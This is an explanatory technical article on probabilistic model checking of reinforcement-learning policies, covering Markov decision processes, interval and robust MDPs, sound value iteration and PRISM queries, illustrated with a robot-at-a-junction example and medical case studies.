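# Model checking reinforcement-learning systems when the environment is only partly known

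## Learned policies, Markov models and what a model checker computes

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system with random behaviour is to meet a requirement. An engineer writes a mathematical model of the system and states the requirement in a formal language. A program called a model checker then works through every behaviour the model allows and returns a probability or a yes-or-no verdict. The first algorithms were developed in the 1980s to prove randomised programs correct. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys later uses, including airbags, pacemakers, wireless protocols and spacecraft designs.

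More recently, researchers have applied model checking to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error how to act. A model checker can compute, for instance, the probability that a trained robot controller runs into a hazard. That probability is only as accurate as the model of the robot's surroundings, which are usually not known exactly. Researchers therefore increasingly represent this uncertainty in the model, so that the guarantee covers every environment consistent with the evidence.

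### States, actions and rewards

The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For each state and action, these probabilities sum to one. A reward function assigns a number to each state and action. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, so anything from the past that still matters, such as an order already placed or the charge left in a battery, has to be part of the state.

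A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. In its most general form, it maps the whole history to a probability distribution over actions. The simplest kind assigns one action to each state, without memory or randomness. Suilen, Badings and colleagues explain in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) that no more elaborate policy does better for many objectives, such as reaching a target with the highest possible probability.

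Reinforcement learning finds a policy without needing the transition probabilities. The agent tries actions and receives a reward or penalty after each one, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by a high total reward become more likely. The usual aim is to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained such an agent to order blood platelets, which expire within about five days. The state records the day of the week, the pending orders and the number of units in stock at each remaining shelf life. The action is the size of the new order, and shortages are penalised five times as heavily as waste. The trained policy is a neural network, as most are today.

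### Fixing the policy leaves a Markov chain

An MDP has no single probability of success, because the outcome depends on what the agent does. Fixing the policy π removes the agent's choices and leaves a Markov chain, in which chance alone determines each move from state s to state s′, with probability P(s, π(s), s′). Questions about the policy's behaviour then have definite numerical answers.

Take a robot at a junction that must reach a goal. It has two actions:

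| Action | Reaches the goal | Enters the hazard | Stays at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Detour | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The goal and the hazard both end the run. If the robot stays at the junction, it chooses again.

Let v be the probability that a robot that always takes the short cut eventually reaches the goal. On each attempt, it reaches the goal with probability 0.7 and stays where it started with probability 0.2, in which case its chance of success is again v. So v = 0.7 + 0.2v, which gives v = 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. A robot that takes the detour succeeds with probability 0.8. The short cut is therefore the better policy, even though a single attempt succeeds less often than the detour, because a robot that stays put loses only time and can try again.

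Suppose that training has produced a policy that always takes the detour. A model checker can check this policy by solving its Markov chain, which gives a 0.8 probability of reaching the goal. It can also optimise over all policies, which gives a maximum probability of 0.875. Only the 0.8 is a guarantee about the robot that will be deployed, because the 0.875 is what the best possible policy would achieve. The model checker can also find the lowest probability over all policies. In this example it is also 0.8, so even an untrained robot choosing at random would reach the goal with at least that probability.

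Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, did both computations on a medical model. Its states are clinical conditions, its actions are combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, and its probabilities come from about 17,000 records of intensive-care patients with sepsis. Gross first computed the highest survival probability any policy could achieve, then trained a policy that reached it. Further analysis of the trained policy's chain showed that its choice of doses depended mainly on the doses already given and little on the patient's condition. The survival probability did not reveal this weakness, which might make the policy fail on patients unlike those in the records.

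### Stating the requirement

A model checker needs the requirement in a form that leaves no room for interpretation. Temporal logic provides one. It adds to ordinary logic a few operators about time, chiefly F ("eventually", or "finally") and U ("until"), and the probabilistic version PCTL adds an operator P for the probability that a run behaves as described. Three formulas for the robot show how they read:

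- P≥0.85 (F goal): "with probability at least 0.85, the robot eventually reaches the goal." This is a reachability objective. It is true of the short-cut policy and false of the detour.
- Pmax=? (¬hazard U goal): "over all policies, what is the highest probability of staying out of the hazard until the robot reaches the goal?" The answer is 0.875.
- Pmax=? (F≤2 goal): "what is the highest probability of reaching the goal within two steps?" The answer is 0.86. The best plan is to try the short cut first and, if the robot is still at the junction, to take the detour, which gives 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8.

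Safety requirements often include a deadline, like the one in the third formula. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that must not reach an unsafe position within 30 steps. For the platelet policy, Gross computed a 2.9% probability that the stock runs out within 200 steps, written P=? (F≤200 empty).

Longer requirements combine the operators. *Robust Verification and Control under Uncertainty* (Parker, 2025) gives the example ¬hazard U (goal1 ∧ F goal2), which requires a robot to avoid a hazard until it reaches a first goal, and then to reach a second. A policy for this task must remember whether the robot has reached the first goal. The model checker tracks progress through the task with a small automaton that it runs alongside the MDP. In the combined model, the requirement is again to reach a certain set of states, so the field relies mostly on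 algorithms for plain reachability.

A policy that earns a high reward is not necessarily likely to reach the goal. If the robot receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, discounted by γ for each step after the first, the short cut is worth 0.7/(1 − 0.2γ) and the detour is still worth 0.8. For any γ below 0.625 the detour earns more, so a perfectly trained agent would learn the policy that is less likely to reach the goal. Practical discount factors are usually much closer to 1, where the two criteria agree in this example. In a larger model it is hard to tell by inspection whether they agree, which is a good reason to check the requirement directly.

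### Value iteration, and when to stop

For one state the equation is easy to solve by hand. For a million states the usual method is value iteration. It starts with the value 1 for goal states and 0 for all others, and then repeatedly replaces the value of each non-final state s by

max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · v(s′),

that is, by the best average value one step ahead. (To check a fixed policy, the program leaves out the maximum and uses the policy's own action.) After k rounds the value of a state is the highest probability of reaching the goal within k steps. The middle column below shows the junction's value. In the first round the detour is the better action, because one step is all there is. From the second round on the short cut wins.

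| Round | Starting from 0 | Starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.872 | 0.876 |
| 4 | 0.8744 | 0.8752 |
| 5 | 0.87488 | 0.87504 |

The values in the middle column approach 0.875 but never reach it, so the program has to stop somewhere. For years the usual rule was to stop once the values barely changed from one round to the next. This rule is unsafe because a small change can mean slow progress as well as a nearly finished computation. Suppose the short cut is the only action, and it leads to the goal with probability 0.0007, leads to the hazard with probability 0.0001, and leaves the robot where it is with probability 0.9992. The goal is still seven times as likely as the hazard, so the true value is still 0.875. But the first round raises the value only from 0 to 0.0007, so a program that stops when the change falls below 0.001 returns 0.0007. With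 a threshold of one in a million, it stops about 0.00125 below the true value, an error more than a thousand times the threshold.

This error has occurred in mature tools. Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, ran the model checkers PRISM and Storm on a small MDP whose true answer is 0.75, with the precision set to one in a million, and both returned 0.7248. The policy can also be wrong. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *The Revised Practitioner’s Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, built a model in which the best policy is to move step by step along a line of states, with an even chance at each step of falling back to the start. The alternative is to jump straight to the end, which succeeds with probability 1/2. The step-by-step policy succeeds with probability 2/3, but its computed value rises so slowly that ordinary value iteration stopped at 0.500, the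 value of the jump.

Verification questions have no discount, because a collision in the thousandth step is as bad as one in the first. A discount factor γ below 1 would remove much of the difficulty, since each round would multiply the remaining error by at most γ.

Interval iteration, which Quatmann and Katoen describe, fixes the problem by computing both a lower and an upper bound. It runs the same update a second time from a starting value of 1, as in the right-hand column of the table. The true value always lies between the two columns, and the program stops when the gap is small enough. After five rounds the gap for the robot is 0.00016, so the midpoint is off by at most 0.00008. The method gave the correct answer on Quatmann and Katoen's small MDP, but it needed roughly 300,000 rounds.

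The model needs some preparation before the upper sequence is computed. If the robot has a third action, "wait", which leaves it at the junction with certainty, the upper bound there stays at its starting value of 1, because waiting always gives an average of 1 one step ahead. A robot that waits for ever never reaches the goal, but the update rule does not account for this. Model checkers therefore first find groups of states in which the agent could remain for ever, merge each group into a single state, and keep only the actions that lead out.

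A proposed upper bound is also easy to test. If the proposed value for the junction is 0.88, one update changes it to 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.876. If an update raises no state's value, the values were already upper bounds. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) uses this fact in an algorithm that iterates from below as usual, guesses an upper bound slightly above the result, and then confirms or rejects the guess with further updates. In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025) use similar tests to let a second, simpler program check the model checker's answer. They obtained valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark problems.

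Rounding errors in computer arithmetic can also cause wrong answers. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, handled them by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. They proved the whole procedure correct in a proof assistant, from the mathematical definition to the low-level code, and the verified program runs about as fast as comparable unverified programs. The numerical part of the problem therefore has good solutions, provided the user selects a sound algorithm.

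### State explosion

The size of the model is harder to deal with. The computation needed to check a reachability objective grows only polynomially with the number of states and transitions, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables in the model, which is known as the state-explosion problem. A robot on a floor of 100 by 100 squares has 10,000 possible positions. Adding 100 battery levels gives a million states, and adding a second robot of the same kind gives a trillion. In the experiments of Chatterjee and colleagues, producing a certificate usually took under a minute for models of up to 100,000 states and usually exceeded the 15-minute limit for models of more than ten million.

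Some much larger models can be checked because their structure is very regular. Parker describes an analysis of how two Bluetooth devices find each other, in which the model has 17,179,869,184 possible starting configurations. Symbolic model checking stores such a model as a compressed diagram, without listing each state. Other methods merge states that behave alike or replace the model with a coarser one.

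A trained policy can also reduce the number of states to check. COOL-MC, the tool that Gross used in both medical studies, starts from the initial state, looks up the policy's action, adds only the states that action can lead to, and repeats the process from those states. The resulting chain leaves out every state the policy never reaches, so it can be small enough to check even when the full MDP is too large. The result applies only to this policy from this initial state. It doesn't show the best achievable performance, and the tool has to rebuild the chain after any retraining.

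When even the chain is too large, statistical model checking simulates many runs and estimates the probability from them, with a stated margin of error. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, reviewed the available tools and found that many use unsound statistics and give incorrect results more often than their stated error rates.

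### What a test measures and what a model checker computes

Most developers evaluate a trained agent by running it many times and averaging the results. Suppose the short-cut robot ends up in the hazard in 125 of 1,000 runs. The estimate is 12.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about two percentage points. The model checker computes the same 12.5% (0.1/0.8) from the model's transition probabilities, so its result has no sampling error, but it is only as accurate as those probabilities.

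Model checking has an advantage over testing when failures are rare. If a policy fails once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs will show no failure about nine times in ten, and 1,000 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above roughly 0.3%. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) adds that a policy determines which states it will meet, so small errors can accumulate over a long run into a failure that could not be predicted from any single decision. A model checker includes every such run and weights it by its exact probability.

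But a test samples the environment's actual probabilities, while a model checker computes its result from the probabilities that somebody wrote into the model. Suppose that the short cut really leads to the goal with probability 0.6 and to the hazard with probability 0.2. The robot then succeeds with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and the detour would have been the better choice. The model checker still returns 0.875, which is correct for the model. The same concern applies to the sepsis model. Its survival probabilities are exact given its transition probabilities, but those are estimates, and the estimates for treatments that doctors seldom chose must rest on few patients.

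Parker separates aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness in the environment itself, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data can reduce. A fair coin has only aleatoric uncertainty, while an unexamined coin with either two heads or two tails has only epistemic uncertainty. Both give heads an even chance on a single toss, but the chance of two heads in a row is 1/4 for the fair coin and 1/2 for the trick coin, because one toss of the trick coin reveals how every later toss will land. An ordinary MDP can represent only aleatoric uncertainty. Someone who estimates a probability of 0.7 for the short cut from ten runs writes down the same model as someone who estimates it from ten thousand, so the model checker returns the same figure for both, with no indication of how much data supports it.

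Three families of models explicitly represent what is unknown. Robust MDPs allow a set of transition probabilities, and the model checker computes the result as if an adversary, called nature, chose the worst of them. Multi-environment MDPs list a finite number of complete candidate environments. One of these is the true environment, but the agent does not know which. Stochastic games represent uncertainty about what other agents will do by treating those agents as players who choose their own actions.

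## A robot whose step probabilities are known only as ranges

Suppose the robot at the junction has tried the short cut only a few dozen times, so its engineer can justify only a range around each of the figures 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The detour is an old route with well-established probabilities.

| Action | Reaches the goal | Enters the hazard | Stays at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cut | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.05 to 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
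| Detour | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |

The short cut's true probabilities could be any three numbers that lie in these ranges and add up to one. A model that gives a lower and an upper bound for each transition probability is called an interval MDP. The bounds are consistent if the lower ones sum to at most one and the upper ones to at least one. Here the sums are 0.75 and 1.3.

Interval MDPs are the simplest robust MDPs. A robust MDP has the states, actions and rewards of an ordinary MDP, but a set of transition functions instead of the single function P. The set can also have other shapes, such as an L1 set, which contains every distribution whose entries differ from an estimated distribution by at most d in total. With the estimate (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and d = 0.2, up to 0.1 of probability could move from the goal to the hazard, because the goal's loss and the hazard's gain both count towards the total.

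Verification researchers studied Markov chains with interval probabilities, and Givan, Leach and Dean brought intervals into AI planning in 2000 under the name bounded-parameter MDPs. In 2005 Iyengar, and independently Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed how to adapt value iteration to much more general sets of transition probabilities. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem worked out in 2013 which sets allow efficient computation.

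### The worst permitted probabilities

A robust guarantee is a success probability that holds even if nature picks the worst transition function in the set.

A robot that always chooses the short cut eventually succeeds with probability g/(g + h), where g is the probability that an attempt leads to the goal and h is the probability that it leads to the hazard. In the worst case, g is low and h is high. The ranges allow g = 0.6 and h = 0.2, with 0.2 left for staying put, so the worst-case value is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The most favourable probabilities are g = 0.8 and h = 0.05, which give 0.8/0.85, or about 0.94. The single estimates gave 0.875, but the data are consistent with anything from 0.75 to 0.94.

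The detour succeeds with probability 0.8 wherever the true step probabilities lie within their ranges, so it is now the better choice when a guarantee is required. If the original estimates are right, the detour's success probability is 0.075 lower than the alternative's, while in the worst case it is 0.05 higher. A worst-case computation does not account for how plausible the worst case is. It is useful to an engineer who must promise a success rate of 0.8, because only the detour guarantees that rate.

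In a larger model nobody can find nature's best choice by inspection. The robust Bellman equation extends the update rule of value iteration with a minimum over nature's options:

v(s) = max over actions a of [ min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of Σ p(s′) · v(s′) ],

where 𝒫(s, a) is the set of permitted distributions over next states after action a in state s. The inner minimum looks like an extra optimisation problem at every step, but for intervals a simple greedy procedure solves it, which Suilen and colleagues set out as follows:

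1. Sort the possible next states by their current value, worst first.
2. Give every next state its lower bound.
3. Spend the remaining probability on the worst state until it reaches its upper bound, then on the next worst, and so on until nothing is left.

Suppose that the current value of the junction is 0.8. The lower bounds of the short cut sum to 0.75, so nature has 0.25 to spend:

| Next state | Current value | Lower bound | Added | Nature's choice |
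|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Junction | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Goal | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |

Adding 0.15 to the hazard's probability brings it to its upper bound of 0.2, and the remaining probability goes to the junction. The short cut is then worth 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.76. This is the worst case for the robot, because any other permitted distribution shifts probability from a worse next state to a better one.

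Robust value iteration repeats this computation for every state and action. If the junction's value starts at 0, the short cut is worth 0.6 and the detour 0.8 after the first round. After the second they are worth 0.76 and 0.8, and these values no longer change. If the short cut is the only action, its value is 0.6, then 0.72, 0.744, 0.7488 and so on, approaching 0.75. Sorting the next states from best to worst instead gives the optimistic values, which approach 0.94 for the short cut. For L1 sets, a similar procedure adds d/2 to the probability of the worst next state and takes the same amount from the best ones.

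Grand-Clément's lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (2026) show that checking a fixed policy against a suitable set of transition probabilities is equivalent to solving an ordinary MDP. In this MDP, nature is the agent, an action is a choice of transition probabilities, and the rewards have the opposite sign. Standard MDP algorithms can therefore be used to verify a policy once training has fixed it.

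In *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft (2024) noted that the available tools for interval MDPs still used the unsafe rule of stopping once the values barely change. They extended the lower and upper bounds used for ordinary MDPs to robust MDPs whose uncertainty sets are intervals, L1 sets or many other shapes. Their prototype solved models with a million states in under a minute.

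Policy iteration, an alternative to value iteration, computes the exact worst-case value of one policy, improves the policy wherever another action does better given that value, and repeats. Value iteration is usually faster for ordinary MDPs. Suilen and colleagues report that researchers tend to prefer policy iteration for robust MDPs because it solves the inner minimum less often, although nobody had tested this preference in a broad experiment. The algorithm in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) iterates on nature's choices instead. It fixes them, finds the agent's best reply by solving an ordinary MDP, and then improves nature's choices with the greedy procedure. On a model with 1,600 states it settled after about five iterations.

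### The robust MDP as a game

The robust MDP can be rewritten as a turn-based stochastic game between the agent and nature, in which the two players have opposite aims and chance decides some of the moves. The agent moves at the junction. If it picks the short cut, the game moves to a new state, "junction, short cut", where nature picks one of the permitted distributions. Chance then draws the next state from that distribution, and the agent moves again.

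The ranges allow infinitely many distributions, but nature needs only a few of them. In a space with one axis for each of the three probabilities, the permitted distributions form a flat hexagon, and every point of the hexagon is a weighted average of its corners. An average can't be worse for the robot than the worst of the values it averages, so nature can restrict itself to the six corners:

| Goal | Hazard | Stay | Success if the robot repeats the short cut |
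|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.750 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.778 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.857 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.889 |
| 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.929 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.941 |

With this translation, the theory of stochastic games applies to these models. Meggendorfer and colleagues used it to show that both the agent and nature can play optimally without memory or randomness when the model's sets of possible probabilities have finitely many corners. Their result covers undiscounted total reward, which includes reaching a goal as the special case where the only reward is 1 for arriving.

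The game is less practical for computation. The translation in *Solving Long-run Average Reward Robust MDPs via Stochastic Games* (2023) takes time proportional to the number of corners, which can grow exponentially with the number of next states. Bahmani and colleagues point to a case where all next states have the same range. For example, if an action has 21 possible next states, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42, the set has 3,879,876 corners. The greedy procedure finds the worst one by sorting 21 numbers. For this reason, Meggendorfer and colleagues use the game to prove their algorithms correct, but the algorithms don't construct it.

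### Which choices nature can combine

The greedy procedure finds the worst distribution for each action separately. This is correct only if the distribution chosen for one action in one state doesn't restrict the choice for any other state-action pair. A set of transition probabilities with this property is called (s,a)-rectangular because it is a product of independent sets, one for each state-action pair, as a rectangle is a product of two intervals. Interval MDPs have this property because their ranges are specified separately for each state-action pair.

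Real uncertainties are often linked. If a wet floor at the junction makes both the short cut and the detour more slippery, the probabilities of slipping under the two actions rise and fall together. The uncertainty set is s-rectangular if such links exist only between actions in the same state, and non-rectangular if they extend across states.

Ignoring a link between probabilities weakens the guarantee. Suppose a drone must fly out and back in a steady wind that helps it in one direction and hinders it in the other. The outward leg succeeds with probability x and the return leg with probability 1 − x, where x lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The trip succeeds with probability x(1 − x), which is never below 0.09. An interval MDP gives each leg its own range from 0.1 to 0.9, so its worst case uses 0.1 for both legs, giving 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. That is still a true lower bound, but it is nine times too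 low, and the error compounds over longer missions. Some methods keep the links, such as those for aircraft whose many transition probabilities depend on a few shared parameters, but they need different algorithms.

The Bellman approach needs some form of rectangularity. Grand-Clément's notes prove that the robust Bellman equation gives the correct worst-case value for all rewards, starting points and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular after all weighted averages of its members are added. The equation takes a separate minimum in each state, so when applied to a linked set, it computes the worst case for the larger, unlinked set that contains it, as in the drone example.

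In s-rectangular sets, the value the agent can expect also depends on whether nature sees the agent's action before choosing. Suilen and colleagues give an example with two actions, a and b, and two next states, one worth 50 and the other 100. Action a leads to the state worth 50 with probability x, action b leads to the state worth 100 with probability x, and x lies between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action, it sets x to 0.9 after a and to 0.1 after b. Both actions then lead to the state worth 50 with probability 0.9, and the agent can expect 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100 = 55. If nature chooses x without seeing the action, the agent can toss a fair coin between a and b. Both states are then equally likely whatever x is, so the agent can expect 75.

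The example also shows why policies for s-rectangular models may have to be random. An agent that always picks a can expect only 55 in the worst case, because nature can choose the probabilities to counter a known policy even without seeing the individual actions. Under (s,a)-rectangularity, randomizing doesn't improve the worst case, since nature chooses the probabilities separately for each action. The appropriate assumption depends on the source of the uncertainty. An opponent who watches the robot may react to its actions, whereas the friction of a floor doesn't depend on the direction the robot has just chosen.

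### Fixed or changing probabilities

If the robot stays at the junction and tries the short cut again, the step probabilities may have changed within the same ranges. Iyengar distinguished static uncertainty, where the probabilities for each state and action are unknown but fixed, from dynamic uncertainty, where they can change within their ranges at every visit, for instance because the floor dries during the run.

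Both versions give the same answer for the robot. The distribution (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is the worst on every attempt, so nature gains nothing by changing it. Iyengar proved that the two versions agree in general on expected reward in (s,a)-rectangular models when the agent's policy has no memory. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that they agree on undiscounted total reward when the sets of distributions have finitely many corners, and also for other closed sets if nature can't change which next states are possible. A model checker can therefore use the dynamic version, which suits value iteration, and the result is also exact for a constant environment.

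The static and dynamic versions can give different values when the requirement depends on what happened earlier. Suppose a lift takes a robot to floor A with probability x and otherwise to floor B, where x again lies between 0.1 and 0.9, and the robot must reach A on its first ride and B on its second. If x is constant, the robot succeeds with probability x(1 − x), which is at least 0.09. If x can change before the second ride, the worst case falls to 0.01. A model checker that tracks the progress of the task has separate states for the two rides, and the greedy procedure picks the worst x for each state separately. It therefore returns 0.01, which is a correct but pessimistic bound for a lift with constant probabilities. Suilen and colleagues mention that the static and dynamic values can also differ in robust POMDPs, where the agent does not observe the state directly, even under (s,a)-rectangularity.

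### How hard the computation is

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem classified robust MDPs by the kind of policy the agent needs and by how hard it is to compute a given policy's worst-case value. The table follows the summary by Suilen and colleagues and applies to discounted reward under static uncertainty. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Intervals and L1 sets are convex, but a finite list of candidate environments is not. "NP-hard" means that no known algorithm is fast in all cases.

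| Set | Links between choices | Policy that suffices | Evaluating a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex | None, (s,a)-rectangular | One action per state | Polynomial |
| Convex | Within a state, s-rectangular | One random mix of actions per state | Polynomial |
| Convex | Across states, non-rectangular | Random, depends on the history | NP-hard |
| Not convex | None, (s,a)-rectangular | One action per state | NP-hard |
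| Not convex | Within a state, s-rectangular | Random, depends on the history | NP-hard |
| Not convex | Across states, non-rectangular | Random, depends on the history | NP-hard |

The first row describes interval MDPs and explains why they are so popular in verification. The policy is a simple lookup table, and its guarantee is cheap to compute. (An agent facing a finite list of environments is in the last row, and it has to learn from its history which environment it is in.)

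Earlier polynomial-time results covered approximate solutions, or assumed that the input lists all the corners of each set, of which there can be exponentially many. Engineers usually describe a set by inequalities instead, as they do when they write down ranges. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, settled part of the exact problem for such inputs. If the set is (s,a)-rectangular, a single linear program of moderate size gives the exact worst-case value of a policy. Deciding whether some policy has a worst-case value of at least κ is therefore in NP, which means that a proposed policy can be checked quickly even if finding one is hard. For a fixed discount factor, policy iteration also finds the best policy in polynomial time.

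That result is of limited use for requirements without a discount, because the bound on the number of iterations grows without limit as γ approaches 1. According to Pérez, when the discount factor is part of the input, the problem is at least as hard as deciding who wins a parity game, in which two players move a token around a graph forever and the highest number that keeps recurring determines the winner. Whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time is a long-standing open question, and a polynomial-time exact method for robust MDPs would show that they can. For s-rectangular sets, where the policy may have to be random, Pérez places the problem in the larger class PSPACE. These are worst-case results, so they are compatible with the good running times that researchers report on practical models.

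### Ranges that include zero

All the short cut's lower bounds are above zero, so nature can make reaching the goal less likely but never impossible. Many algorithms depend on this condition, which Suilen and colleagues call graph preservation because every permitted transition function then has the same graph of possible moves. If a range starts at zero, nature can delete that transition by setting its probability to zero.

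For a requirement without a deadline, the guarantee can depend entirely on whether the lower bound on a probability is zero or just very small. Suppose that there is no detour and no hazard, and that each attempt at the short cut either reaches the goal or leaves the robot at the junction. If the probability of reaching the goal is at least one in a billion, the robot eventually succeeds with probability 1. If the lower bound is exactly 0, nature can choose 0 at every attempt and keep the robot at the junction for ever, so the guaranteed success probability drops to 0. Data alone can rarely settle whether an event is impossible or only very unlikely.

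Sometimes no choice of probabilities within the ranges is best. Meggendorfer and colleagues describe an action that leads to the goal with probability p and to a failure state with probability p², and otherwise changes nothing. For p > 0, repeating the action eventually reaches the goal with probability p/(p + p²) = 1/(1 + p), which approaches 1 as p shrinks. At p = 0, the probability of success is 0. The optimistic value is therefore 1, but no choice of p attains it.

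A lower bound of 0 can also prevent the upper bounds that make value iteration reliable from converging to the true value. In the example with no detour and a lower bound of 0, an upper sequence that starts at 1 stays at 1 for ever, although the true value is 0. The usual fix is to merge states in which the agent could remain for ever. This assumes that the agent can leave at any time, but here nature can keep it there by setting the probability of leaving to 0. Merging still works if nature can't change the set of possible next states, an assumption Meggendorfer and colleagues call constant support. Without this assumption, they still obtained two-sided bounds for maximising total reward, which includes reaching a goal, but some other objectives may require checking exponentially many combinations of transitions that nature could delete.

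*Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient method for deciding whether the agent can reach its target with probability 1, and it works even when some lower bounds are zero. The algorithm starts from the target and works backwards, adding each state in which some action has a positive chance of entering the collected set whatever nature does. Nature can keep the agent away from the target for ever from any state left over. The algorithm deletes these states, along with every state in which nature can move the agent towards them with positive probability whatever the agent does. It also removes any action that risks entering a deleted state, and it repeats the search until there is nothing more to delete. The agent can reach the target with probability 1 from exactly the states that remain. In the example, the algorithm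 keeps the junction if the lower bound is 0.001 and deletes it if the lower bound is 0.

The algorithm needs only yes-or-no answers about which transitions nature can force or prevent, and the number of these queries grows at most with the cube of the number of states. Asadi and colleagues tested it on slippery grids of up to 80 by 80 squares and on standard verification models of up to 10,000 states, with a limit of one minute per problem. On the 288 problems that an earlier method based on stochastic games could also handle in principle, the new algorithm solved 283 and the earlier one solved 81. The earlier method computes a long-run average reward, which is more than this question requires, so the comparison mainly shows how much less computation the yes-or-no question takes. The paper also proves that almost-sure and limit-sure success coincide in these models, meaning that if the agent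 can get its success probability arbitrarily close to 1, some policy achieves exactly 1.

Bahmani and colleagues call an interval MDP stable if every transition is either impossible or has a lower bound above zero. For stable models, the usual procedure is correct for requirements about behaviour that goes on forever, such as "visit the charging station again and again". The model checker first finds the states from which the agent can meet the requirement with probability 1, then computes the worst-case probability of reaching one of them.

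In unstable models this procedure can give the wrong answer. Bahmani and colleagues construct a model in which the agent has two actions in one state. Action b wins with probability 1/3 and otherwise loses. After action a, nature can send the agent back to the same state, but if this happens for ever, the agent has met the requirement. Always choosing a therefore wins with probability at least 2/3. The procedure instead selects b and returns 1/3, because nature can stop action a from ever reaching a state where winning is certain. To get the right answer, the model checker has to solve the full game, in which the agent also wins if nature holds it back for ever.

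Stability also affects which automata can be used to track progress through a requirement. Some small automata guess which part of the requirement the run will fulfil. In stable models, a suitable class of these automata gives correct results because only chance can make a guess wrong. In unstable models, nature can choose probabilities after the guess to make it fail. The model checker then needs automata whose choices can always be made from the past alone, and these can be much larger. Bahmani and colleagues therefore developed their fast algorithms for stable models only. After checking each model for stability, they ran the algorithms on models of a drone and a spacecraft with up to 7,200 states and 14.9 million transitions.

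### Robust queries in practice

PRISM accepts interval MDPs directly. In the notation of PRISM's *Uncertain Models*, a page of the tool's manual, a range simply takes the place of a probability. With the junction as state 0, the goal as state 1 and the hazard as state 2, the short cut is

`[shortcut] s=0 -> [0.6,0.8]:(s'=1) + [0.05,0.2]:(s'=2) + [0.1,0.3]:(s'=0);`

A query then has to specify two directions, the first for the policy and the second for nature's choice within the ranges. For the robot, the four combinations give these answers:

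| Query | Policy | Nature | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Pmaxmin=? [ F "goal" ]` | Maximises | Minimises | 0.8 |
| `Pmaxmax=? [ F "goal" ]` | Maximises | Maximises | 0.941 |
| `Pminmin=? [ F "goal" ]` | Minimises | Minimises | 0.75 |
| `Pminmax=? [ F "goal" ]` | Minimises | Maximises | 0.8 |

Pmaxmin is the robust query for an event that the agent wants. For an event to avoid, the robust query is Pminmax, and `Pminmax=? [ F "hazard" ]` returns 0.2, the lowest risk that the robot can guarantee. The Pminmin result shows that every policy reaches the goal with probability at least 0.75 if the ranges are right. Fixing a policy produces an interval Markov chain, for which PRISM uses the shorter forms Pmin and Pmax. For the policy that always takes the short cut, they return 0.75 and 0.941.

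An engineer can also find out how much uncertainty a policy tolerates by making the bounds depend on a constant, as in the interval exercise of PRISM's tutorial. Suppose each of the short cut's estimates 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 can be off by up to e. In the worst case, the goal's probability is 0.7 − e and the hazard's is 0.1 + e, which gives the short cut a value of (0.7 − e)/0.8. This falls below the detour's 0.8 when e exceeds 0.06, so the short cut remains the robust choice only if the engineer knows its probabilities to within six percentage points.

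PRISM can check reachability, temporal-logic requirements and expected reward until a target is reached, but it requires the uncertainty to be expressed as intervals. When Suilen and colleagues surveyed the tools in 2024, Storm could also check basic interval MDPs. It had somewhat less support for writing the models, but was stronger on models whose probabilities are formulas over parameters. *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) presents a package for the Julia programming language that runs robust value iteration on graphics processors and can calculate with exact fractions, which removes rounding errors. It used less memory than PRISM in all the package's benchmarks. However, Meggendorfer and colleagues found an unsound stopping rule in both PRISM and IntervalMDP.jl, and exact fractions do not fix this problem. A user who needs a guarantee should check which rule the installed version applies, or use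 a tool that returns both a lower and an upper bound.

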